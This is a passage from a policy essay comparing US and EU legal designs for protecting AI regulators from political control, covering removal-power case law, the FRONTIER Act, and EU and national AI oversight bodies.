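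Nine years later the Court allowed an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term, without giving any of the reasons the statute allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC exercised none of the president's power, because it investigated and reported for Congress and recommended remedies to the courts. Congress then created more agencies of this kind. By 1937 a committee appointed by Roosevelt counted a dozen, and complained of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

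The founding American case for protected tenure protected Humphrey, a commissioner who sympathised with the firms he regulated. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Humphrey had close connections to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. He publicly called the agency "an instrument of oppression".

### Why a single director fared worse

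In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a second exception. After Watergate, Congress had let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could dismiss the counsel only for good cause. Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official under investigation, argued that this was unconstitutional. Seven of the eight justices who took part disagreed. They could not rely on the reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor*, because prosecuting people is plainly executive work. Instead, they upheld the protection because it did not stop the president from doing his own job. The counsel was an inferior officer, meaning one who works under more senior officials, and was appointed for a single investigation, without power to make policy.

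In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend protection from dismissal to an official who led an agency alone. The bureau had a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, so neither the president nor Congress could restrain it through the annual budget. When the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California law firm, the firm refused to comply and challenged the director's protection. An AI developer could do the same if an inspector asked for its test logs.

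Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, treated the two earlier cases as the only exceptions to the president's power of removal. The first covered expert commissions with several members and limited executive power, and the second covered inferior officers with narrow duties. The director fitted neither exception. Roberts objected that one unelected person could make far-reaching decisions without having to persuade any colleagues, and that some presidents might never choose a director. If every director completed a five-year term, a one-term president would have a one-in-five chance of never appointing one. A commission with staggered terms gives each president some seats to fill.

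Nearly all the features that make the British Comptroller and Auditor General attractive as a model for AI oversight counted against the director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice Roberts saw the director's term, which could outlast a president's, as part of the problem, and he thought the bureau's secure budget made it worse. He suggested that Congress could turn the bureau into a commission, so in 2020 someone designing an AI overseer with protection from removal had a legal reason to give it several heads rather than one.

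Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought Roberts had this backwards, because individuals are easier to supervise than groups. She was probably right about control, since replacing one director is easier than replacing most of a commission. Roberts had a better point about concentrated power, but that is a reason to prefer commissions for important decisions, and it does not explain why the president's constitutional authority should depend on how many people lead an agency.

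In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court rejected another argument for protecting a single director from dismissal. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also had one head whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Its defenders argued that this was lawful because the agency had much narrower powers than the consumer bureau. The Court replied that the rule does not depend on how much power an agency has. The sole head of an AI regulator therefore could not keep the same protection on the ground that the agency supervised only a handful of companies.

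The Court also ruled that the agency's past decisions were not automatically void. The shareholders who had sued needed to show that the protection from dismissal had itself harmed them. In *Seila Law*, the Court likewise struck down only the protection and left the bureau in place. A developer that won such a case against an AI regulator would probably still be regulated, but by someone the president could dismiss. That outcome might satisfy a developer on good terms with the White House.

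### The commission loses its advantage

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over similar dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Slaughter won in the district court, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while it considered the case.

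Roberts again wrote for the majority. He treated the FTC's work as executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the idea that Congress may restrict the removal of members of an agency with no executive power at all. *Slaughter* thereby ended the advantage that *Seila Law* had given to commissions. If an AI regulator has the FTC's powers, Congress cannot protect its leaders from removal by the president, whether it has one head or five.

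In the majority opinion, Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Supporters of a single, protected AI officer make the same complaint about divided duties. But Roberts concluded that responsibility has to run to the president, since voters can remove a president but not a regulator. American law therefore puts accountability to the president ahead of protecting a regulator's tenure.

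Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She relied on the long practice of protecting commissioners, who lead dozens of agencies, from dismissal, and argued that the first Congress had not decided whether it could limit the president's power to dismiss officials. In a related criticism, *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that *Slaughter* adopts the "unitary executive theory", under which the president controls all executive power, although the Court had explicitly rejected that theory in *Morrison*.

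Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies vast powers to make rules and judge disputes, possibly because it expected their leaders to be independent. The president now in effect holds those powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might escape one agency's investigation only to face a new rule from another. The same danger would arise if Congress gave an AI commission power over the release of models. A president could use that power to reward friendly developers and punish others, and could immediately fire any commissioner who objected.

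The Federal Reserve may remain an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve director argue her case when Trump dismissed her for cause, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). *Slaughter* leaves room for this exception because the Federal Reserve may follow the tradition of the first two national banks, which presidents did not fully control. An AI regulator has no comparable precedent from the 1790s.

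### An officer who works for Congress

The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the closest American counterpart to Britain's Comptroller. A commission of congressional leaders suggests names, and the president makes the appointment with the Senate's consent. The Comptroller General serves a single fifteen-year term, so a president who serves four years has about a 27 per cent chance of making the appointment. The Comptroller General can be removed only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress on one of a few listed grounds, such as neglect of duty or a felony. The president must sign the resolution, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

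In 1985 Congress passed a law to reduce the federal deficit that let the Comptroller General determine how much to cut from each programme and required the president to make the cuts. The Supreme Court struck down this power in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that officers obey whoever can remove them. Since Congress could remove the Comptroller General, it would in effect be carrying out its own laws, which the Constitution forbids. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the limits on removal made the Comptroller General unusually independent.

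Burger's reasoning about the threat of removal closely resembles the European court's in the Hungarian case. But the European court concluded that the officer needed protection, while the American court concluded that the officer could not execute the law.

An officer of Congress can still investigate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court distinguished between gathering information, which can help Congress make laws, and suing people who break them, which is the executive's job. Roberts repeated the distinction in *Slaughter* and accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it. Congress could therefore create an AI inspector, with the same tenure as the Comptroller General, to test models, collect incident reports and publish the results. The inspector could not fine a developer, license a model or forbid its release.

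Access to the models would be the difficult part. Congress can subpoena companies for information it needs for legislation, and it could let an officer gather such information on its behalf. But if every developer had to submit each new model to the officer, developers would argue that this amounted to law enforcement. A court might agree, especially if the officer also decided whether a developer had complied. A legally safer design would let the officer choose which models to examine and leave a department to act against developers that refused, but the officer's access would then depend on someone whom the president can dismiss.

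The GAO's record supports the premise that protected officers publish unwelcome findings. In May 2025, four months after the inspectors general lost their posts, the GAO concluded that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers. It went on to make further findings against the administration, and the Comptroller General stayed in office. But the findings were not binding, and the administration rejected them.

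Congress can also punish its own officer by cutting funding. In the summer of 2025, members of a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget of about $812 million roughly in half, although Congress eventually kept it level. In 1995, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s, by ending the office's funding. An AI inspector who reported to Congress would be safe from the president but could lose funding in the same way if developers persuaded enough members that the inspector's reports were bad for American industry.

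### Inspectors with a narrow task

*Morrison* might allow Congress to protect an AI investigator inside the executive branch from removal, if the investigator's duties were narrow enough. The Secretary of Commerce could appoint someone to investigate one serious incident, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Until the report was finished, the Secretary could remove the investigator only for good cause. That would help prevent a government from ending an embarrassing inquiry early.

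*Slaughter* did not overrule *Morrison*, but its broad rule about subordinates could also cover an investigator. Even if the *Morrison* exception survives, it would not protect an official who wrote rules for the whole industry. It also would not help much before an incident, when an overseer has to decide which of many models might be dangerous.

Congress can also improve scrutiny without limiting the president's power to dismiss officials. It can set a deadline for officials to send it test results, which would also bind a dismissed official's successor, and require officials to give written reasons when they reject a finding. Judges with life tenure can enforce these duties.

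### A private regulator under the SEC

A private body offers another way around the president's power of removal, because its managers are not federal officials. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for it and elect part of its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Under a plan modelled on FINRA, frontier AI developers would pay for a body that reported to the SEC.

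This would be less independent of the president than it looks. As Gorsuch noted, no statute ever protected the SEC's commissioners from dismissal, though presidents generally behaved as if one did. After *Slaughter*, that custom gives commissioners little protection. A president who wanted weak AI rules could tell the commissioners to reject strict ones and replace anyone who refused.

Courts also expect a public agency to stay in charge of a private regulator. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If an AI body needed similar approval before it could halt a release, the SEC would have to act within hours or days. Because the SEC's expertise is in whether companies mislead investors, it would also need staff who could judge evidence about dangers such as biological weapons.

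Congress cannot avoid the limits on protecting officials from dismissal by calling a body private if the government chooses its leaders. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up a nonprofit board to inspect accounting firms, and the SEC appointed its members. The Supreme Court treated them as federal officers in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The SEC could dismiss them only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection because of this combination.

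An AI body would therefore have to depend to some extent on either the government or the developers. If the government chose its leaders, the president would probably have power over them. Letting developers choose them would reduce the president's influence but increase the risk of capture. FINRA can risk offending any one of the more than 3,000 firms it supervises, but an AI body would supervise only a handful.

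### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill as introduced gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. One line in its definitions creates the post and provides only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the holder. The bill sets no fixed term, limit on removal or requirement for Senate confirmation, and it provides no money for the office. Officials who make an appointment can ordinarily end it, so the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at any time. Developers would pay fees to cover only the cost of a register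 of large developers. The June draft on which the bill was based would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) still reported those terms in November.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans and write rules for licensing private verifiers. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and about every three months large developers would also have to summarise the risks of models they use internally. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for which models and companies the law covers, but could not lower them. An Under Secretary sympathetic to the industry could therefore narrow the law's coverage, while a stricter successor could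 not extend it beyond its original limits.

Congress could not simply add protected tenure to this post. The Constitution requires the president to nominate the most senior officers, but Congress may let department heads appoint inferior officers. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted that a department head could appoint the members of a health panel, partly because he could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations. If the Secretary of Commerce could neither dismiss the Under Secretary at will nor review the Under Secretary's decisions, the Under Secretary might no longer count as an inferior officer, and the appointment would be open to challenge.

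Private verifiers would do most of the inspection. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would have a legal right of access to the developer's records, staff and systems. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have it softened first. These are strong provisions, although the developer still chooses the verifier. How freely the verifier could criticize its client would depend on conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary has yet to write.

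The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, is the only officer in the bill with strong protection from dismissal. The GAO would report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry, but it would have no duty to examine the models or the Under Secretary's decisions. Congress could add both duties without conflicting with *Bowsher*, because the GAO would still only be investigating.

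Only the Secretary, a politically accountable official, could stop a model. If the model's development, release or internal use posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Under Secretary, even if the Under Secretary disagreed. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, and the developer could challenge a final order before federal judges in Washington.

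Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The bill's weak point is that nobody would have to tell Congress about the referral if the Secretary issued no order. A small amendment could add a duty to report and explain such refusals without interfering with the president's power to dismiss anyone.

State attorneys general would provide a check that the president could not remove. Most are elected by their states' voters, and the bill would let them receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal case ended. An administration that favoured a developer could therefore delay a state's case by filing its own lawsuit and pursuing it slowly.

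Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Debate over the FRONTIER Act has since centred on state law. The original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

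A rival bill would give a different department the power to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, both departments might claim the same power. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section.

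### ControlAI's commission and the Super Intelligence Force

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes a bipartisan commission. A legal rule on party balance does not guarantee that a commission will stay bipartisan. No more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may belong to one party, but this restricts only whom the president may appoint. Trump dismissed the Democratic members and did not have to fill their seats. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, has six seats and needs four votes for most decisions. Trump removed its Democratic chair in February 2025, and after other members left, it had too few members to make those decisions.

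A commission that advised Congress could be better protected from the president. The two parties' leaders in Congress choose the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for two-year terms, and the president has no part in the choice. The commission holds hearings and publishes an annual report. ControlAI's commission could work the same way if it investigated AI developers and recommended laws. If it also had to stop a company from building a dangerous system, it would need executive power, and its members would lose their protection from the president.

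A presidential appointee leads the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October 2026, and the president can replace that person at any time. The force could be useful for coordinating departments in an emergency, since they know its head has the president's support, but it would be a poor place for an inspector whose findings might embarrass the president. Because it began with a presidential announcement and not an act of Congress, a later president could also end it without a vote.

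Congress has some control through money. Under a law dating from 1944, an agency more than a year old generally cannot spend money from other agencies' budgets without specific approval from Congress. A president can often avoid this limit by placing a new unit inside an existing agency. But if the Force became a separate agency, it would need Congress's support by October 2027.

The table shows who would control each arrangement. For the two plans that are not yet bills, its entries follow the usual rules for bodies of that type.

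| Overseer | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who pays | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act | the Secretary of Commerce | the Secretary, at will | Commerce Department; developers' fees cover only the register | House bill, with a rewrite under way |
| FINRA-style body | its own board, which the developers partly elect | the board, under SEC supervision | the developers | proposal |
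| ControlAI's commission, if it enforces rules | the president, with the Senate's consent | the president, at will | Congress | proposal |
| ControlAI's commission, if it only advises Congress | leaders of both parties in Congress | Congress can provide protection | Congress | proposal |
| Super Intelligence Force | the president | the president, at will | the executive branch, from money Congress provides | announced in October 2026 |
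| *For comparison:* Comptroller General | the president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, on listed grounds and normally with the president's signature | Congress | existing office |

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for an overseer that works for Congress. Democrats won both chambers, so from January a Republican president will face a Congress with good reason to want its own information about AI developers. But passing a law over his objections will be harder. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

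An inspector who reports to Congress also needs a committee that will read the reports and summon the companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the proposal.

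## What European Union law requires

European Union law requires some regulators to be protected from governments, whereas American law makes it hard to protect a regulator from the president. The EU requirement is strictest for data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law. The AI Act sets a weaker requirement for the national authorities that enforce much of the Act. Neither requirement covers the EU AI Office, which supervises OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier developers.

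### Germany and the "mere risk" of influence

An EU directive of 1995 required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase. In all 16 German states, the authorities that checked companies' use of personal data worked under the scrutiny of the state government, which could in principle overturn their decisions. The officials who checked public bodies answered only to a parliament. The European Commission, which can sue member states for breaking EU law, took Germany to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

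In *Commission v Germany* (2010), Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies they supervised, and described the state governments' scrutiny as the administration monitoring itself. The CJEU disagreed and held that a public body is normally independent if it can act freely, without instructions or pressure, and that the word "complete" also ruled out indirect influence from any source, including the government.

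The Court listed reasons a government might prefer weak enforcement. The government might be a partner in a project that uses the data, or want a company's databases for tax collection or policing. It might also favour companies that matter to the regional economy. Ministers who want AI investment have similar interests.

The judges accepted that the state governments wanted only to ensure that the authorities followed the law. They held that the "mere risk" of political influence still broke the rule, for two reasons. An authority might comply in advance with the government's wishes, a danger the Court raised again in the Hungarian case, and the public had to be able to trust the authority's impartiality.

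The advocate general who advised the Court, Ján Mazák, had wanted evidence that scrutiny hindered the authorities. "The Commission cannot merely make assertions that this is so," he wrote. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* agrees with him and adds that someone, probably the state, must be able to stop a supervisor who behaves badly. The judgment cites no instance of a state government interfering, and Germany said its system had worked for almost 30 years. The Court's test is easier to defend for new bodies than for existing ones, because a legislature creating an AI inspector has no record to examine and can only ask what pressure its design would allow.

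### Germany's argument from democracy

Germany also argued that independence on this scale was undemocratic. It said that in a democracy officials take instructions from a government that answers to parliament, and that this matters most when officials can interfere with the rights of citizens and companies. Chief Justice Roberts used much the same argument in *Slaughter* to reach the opposite result from the European judges.

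The CJEU agreed that democracy is a principle of EU law but found that this principle allows public bodies outside the ordinary chain of command. Parliament or the government can appoint the heads of such a body. Parliament can also define its powers and require it to report, and courts can review its decisions. The CJEU called a complete absence of parliamentary influence "inconceivable" and noted that the directive did not require it.

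The ruling lets elected politicians choose the officials and write their instructions into law, but not intervene in individual cases. That arrangement suits an inspector of AI developers well. The ruling's reasoning also extends somewhat beyond inspection, because data protection authorities have to strike a "fair balance" between privacy and the free movement of data, which involves a judgement about values. But the legislature had already named the interests to be balanced, and the courts could check the result. The ruling therefore supports giving the same protection to an AI enforcer who applies a risk limit set by the legislature, but not to one who sets the limit.

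### Austria: an independent commission with borrowed staff

In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the CJEU held that freedom from instructions was essential but not sufficient for the independence of Austria's Data Protection Commission. The commission had six part-time members with five-year terms, and the law freed them from instructions "of any kind". Austria had argued that this made the commission as independent as a court.

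One problem was that the member who managed the commission's daily business had always been an official of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. That official's superior assessed their work and could influence their promotion, which gave them a reason to avoid trouble. The commission's entire office also consisted of staff from the Chancellery, which the commission was supposed to supervise. Because the members had other jobs, they relied heavily on these staff. Finally, the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about every aspect of the commission's work.

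The Austrian commission had several members and fixed terms, but it still depended on the Chancellery. A British AI commission could have the same weakness if its testers remained Cabinet Office employees.

Balthasar (2013), in *‘Complete Independence’ of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities*, considers the Austrian ruling far more moderate than the German one. It was more moderate on money, since the judges allowed a ministry to hold the authority's budget as long as this did not undermine its independence. But it went further on staff, because the Court found a breach even though nobody in the Austrian government could instruct the commission's members. In the German case, state governments could in principle replace an authority's decision with their own.

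In 2014, Austria replaced its data protection commission with an authority under a single head, which EU law also permits. The European Commission brought a third case, against Hungary for dismissing its data protection commissioner, and said it would not hesitate to intervene again, according to *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities*.

### Article 52 and Article 70

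The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, turned much of this reasoning into detailed rules, most of them in Article 52. The corresponding provision of the AI Act is Article 70, which covers two kinds of national authority. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems that are on sale or in use, and notifying authorities approve the organisations that certify them. The table compares the GDPR's text, as reproduced in *CHAPTER VI* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), with the amended AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 70*.

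| Subject | GDPR, Article 52 | AI Act, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "complete independence" (clause 1) | authorities act "independently, impartially and without bias" (clause 1) |
| Outside influence | members stay free of it, direct or indirect (clause 2) | no rule |
| Instructions | members neither seek nor take them (clause 2) | no rule |
| Conduct | no action incompatible with the members' duties (clause 3) | the same (clause 1) |
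| Other jobs | no incompatible occupation during the term (clause 3) | no rule |
| Resources | whatever the authority needs to work effectively (clause 4) | adequate resources, with expertise in listed subjects and a yearly review (clause 3); a report to the Commission every two years (clause 6) |
| Staff | the authority chooses its own staff and alone directs them (clause 5) | no rule |
| Budget | separate and public, with financial control that does not affect independence (clause 6) | no rule |

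The GDPR's next two articles protect the tenure of data protection authorities' members. Member states must appoint members through a transparent procedure and, apart from some of the first appointments, give them terms of at least four years. They may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. Article 70 of the AI Act has no similar rules. A minister could dismiss the head of a national AI authority at will and staff the office with the ministry's own officials, unless the word "independently" is read to forbid it.

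The word "independently" arguably does forbid some of this. In the German case, the judges found that independence normally means freedom from instructions and pressure, and only then considered what "complete" added. But the EU's legislators had Article 52 as a model and chose to leave most of it out. The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights also expressly require independent supervision of data protection, but not of AI. Until the Court interprets Article 70, a national AI authority cannot safely count on more than freedom from direct orders.

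The AI Act is stricter than the GDPR about expertise. Authorities must always have enough staff who understand AI technologies, computing, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Act also requires more independence where the police, border authorities or courts use high-risk AI than for other uses. In those cases, Article 74 requires member states to choose either a data protection authority or a body with equivalent protection.

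Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act favours a single head over several. The GDPR gives the same protection to an authority's "member or members", and Article 70 of the AI Act lets a country divide the work among as many authorities as it chooses.

### The AI Office and its powers

Article 70 binds only national authorities, which do not supervise the developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act gives that task to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. The Office has no legal existence of its own. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission (definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*). Its staff are Commission officials whose superiors can instruct and reassign them.

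The Commission and its AI Office also promote the AI industry. The European Commission (2024) decision that set up the Office requires it to "promote innovation ecosystems" with companies and start-ups. Japan's nuclear inspectors worked in a ministry with a similar combination of aims, but the comparison is only partial because of the AI Office's legal powers and the courts' control over it.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, outlines the powers over models that the Office gained in August 2026. An investigation would normally run as follows:

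1. The Commission asks a developer for documents and information about a model.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it can evaluate the model. It can require access through a software interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
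4. If the developer breaks the rules, withholds access or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Office's powers give it the legal right of access that AISI lacks, so the European arrangement is much more independent of developers than the British one.

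The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for certain AI systems in addition to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. National authorities, which must act independently, cannot supervise those systems.

The Act gives the Office one independent source of warnings, a scientific panel of outside experts that can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk across the EU. The experts must be independent of AI developers and may neither seek nor take instructions, the same wording the GDPR uses. But the Commission selects the experts and decides whether to act on an alert.

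Under Article 70, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use. The Supervisor is a single officer with a five-year term whom only the Court of Justice can dismiss. If the European Parliament uses a chatbot, the Supervisor oversees that use, but Commission officials oversee the company that trained the underlying model.

### Whether to move the Office out of the Commission

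The main argument for a separate body is the Court's reasoning in the German case. The Commission wants AI investment in Europe, uses AI itself and may favour companies that matter to the European economy. It also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. An official who wants to recall an American model may have to persuade colleagues who are trying to avoid American tariffs. The Commission itself persuaded the Court to adopt a test under which nobody would have to prove that such pressure had changed a decision.

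The Commission's defenders can answer that it is already independent of national governments. The EU's founding treaty requires it to be "completely independent", and commissioners may not take instructions from any government. A new agency could be less independent, because representatives of national governments sit on the management boards of most EU agencies. It would also change accountability, because the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign. These powers keep commissioners answerable, but they leave the commissioner in charge of AI without protection from the president.

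A competition case gives some evidence for both sides. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services, while President Trump was threatening to retaliate against European rules on American technology companies. According to news reports, the EU's trade commissioner had first delayed the decision because of tariff negotiations. The Commission was willing to punish a powerful American company, but trade policy seems to have affected the timing. A delay of a few days does little harm in an advertising case that has already lasted years, but it could matter far more if the Office had found a dangerous model on sale.

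EU law also limits what a separate agency could do. Since *Meroni v High Authority* in 1958, the Court has not allowed EU institutions to hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. It relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban certain financial trades in emergencies because the law set precise conditions. That agency also supervises credit rating companies and can fine them. An AI agency could therefore probably test models, publish results and fine developers for breaking clearly defined rules. A broad power to decide which risks justify a recall across the EU would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

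This is a stronger argument for moving the inspectors than for moving the whole Office. A separate agency could examine models and publish its findings, while the Commission still decided whether to recall a model and had to explain any refusal. However, the small evaluation unit could lose staff in a reorganisation. The EU could get part of the benefit sooner by publishing the scientific panel's alerts, with trade secrets removed, along with the Commission's response to each.

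Supervision at EU level, whichever body does it, stops developers from choosing a lenient national regulator through where they put their European headquarters. Under a system like the GDPR's, Ireland might have become the lead supervisor of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices in Dublin.

### Poland: one new body inside a ministry's budget

National authorities still enforce the AI Act against most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Poland and Ireland have organised this work in nearly opposite ways.

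Most countries are dividing the task among existing regulators. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) reported in March that France planned to involve 14 bodies. Poland instead created the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish) as its only market surveillance authority for AI. The government argued that AI specialists are scarce, so it would be wasteful for every regulator to build its own team and they would compete for the same people. These reasons concern cost more than independence, but they also apply to frontier oversight, where specialists are even scarcer.

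KRiBSI is a commission with a prominent chair. The bill provided for the chair, two deputies and representatives of the competition, telecoms, financial and broadcasting regulators, according to TVN24's *Rząd szykuje kontrolę nad AI w Polsce. Komisja przyjęła projekt ustawy*. The bill also gave the commission power to inspect companies, fine them and take unlawful systems off the market. The four regulators bring knowledge of their own fields, which a single new officer would have to acquire. If all seven members have equal votes, the regulators' four representatives can also outvote the chair and both deputies.

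The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate. Because the Sejm's term is four years, the chair will normally outlast the parliament that appointed them. At least on paper, this is stronger protection than Article 70 requires.

The commission's weak point is its staffing. Earlier drafts gave it its own bureau with a separate legal identity, but the government dropped this after the finance ministry objected to the cost, according to Króliński. The February 2026 draft put the Ministry of Digital Affairs in charge of the commission's staff, budget and infrastructure. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reports that the ministry also provides organisational support under the law as passed. This arrangement resembles the Austrian one that the Court rejected. If KRiBSI were a data protection authority, the ministry probably could not lawfully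 supervise its staff's careers, but it is uncertain whether the AI Act forbids this.

The first chair also comes from that ministry. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that Pamela Krzypkowska was deputy director of one of its departments and the only candidate three days before nominations closed. She had earlier worked for Microsoft. At the ministry she was responsible for Poland's national language model, PLLuM, and for building two AI computing centres. She knows the technology well, but the commission may have to examine systems built on a model that she helped to produce. The commission's remit also includes making the Polish AI sector more innovative and competitive.

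The law passed on 3 July 2026, and most of it took effect on 11 August, according to Spider's Web's *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026). The Sejm chose Krzypkowska on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. By 30 September she was in post and complaints about AI had begun to arrive, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). Some of the rules on inspections and enforcement were set to start later, on 28 October, and the law required the full commission to meet by November. The commission has therefore had too little time to show how it handles a dispute with the ministry. A useful early sign would be whether it investigates a system the ministry has funded.

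### Ireland: a coordinator without a sector

Ireland left enforcement with its existing regulators and created an office to coordinate them. For example, the Central Bank oversees AI in the financial firms it regulates, and the Data Protection Commission deals with personal data. These regulators can make unannounced inspections, examine training and testing data, and prohibit systems that appear dangerous, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* (2026). The AI Office of Ireland helps them share information, keeps a national register that includes serious incidents, and is the country's contact point for the EU.

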